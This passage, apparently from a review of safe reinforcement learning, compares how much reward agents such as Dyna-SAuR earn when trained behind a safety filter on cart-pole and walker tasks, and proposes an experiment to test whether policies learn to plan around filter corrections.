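Dyna-SAuR provides some evidence that learning with a filter in place works in practice. Its policy maximises the reward it earns after the filter's corrections. On the cart and pole, where the cart had to reach a target at the edge of the permitted area, Dyna-SAuR performed better than PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL. On the walker, it matched PPO-Lagrangian.

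Infoprop-Dyna, which has no filter, earned more reward than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks. This is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, since Dyna-SAuR builds on Infoprop-Dyna and both started with the same data. The result suggests that the filter reduced reward even though the policy had learned to work with it. But Dyna-SAuR also retrained its policy from scratch in every round, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. In the UPSi experiments, by contrast, agents that trained with a filter earned about as much reward as agents without one.

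How much reward a policy loses to a safety filter depends partly on how strict the filter is. When Eisele and colleagues removed the penalty for restrictiveness, the filter still prevented failures on the cart-pole task, but the policy received less reward. Even a policy that learns which actions its filter allows can't recover the reward from safe actions that the filter blocks.

These experiments compare learning with a filter to learning without one. An experiment could answer Koller and colleagues' objection more directly by training one policy with a filter and another without it, then running both behind the same filter. If the policy trained with the filter earned clearly more reward, that would show it had learned to plan around the corrections.
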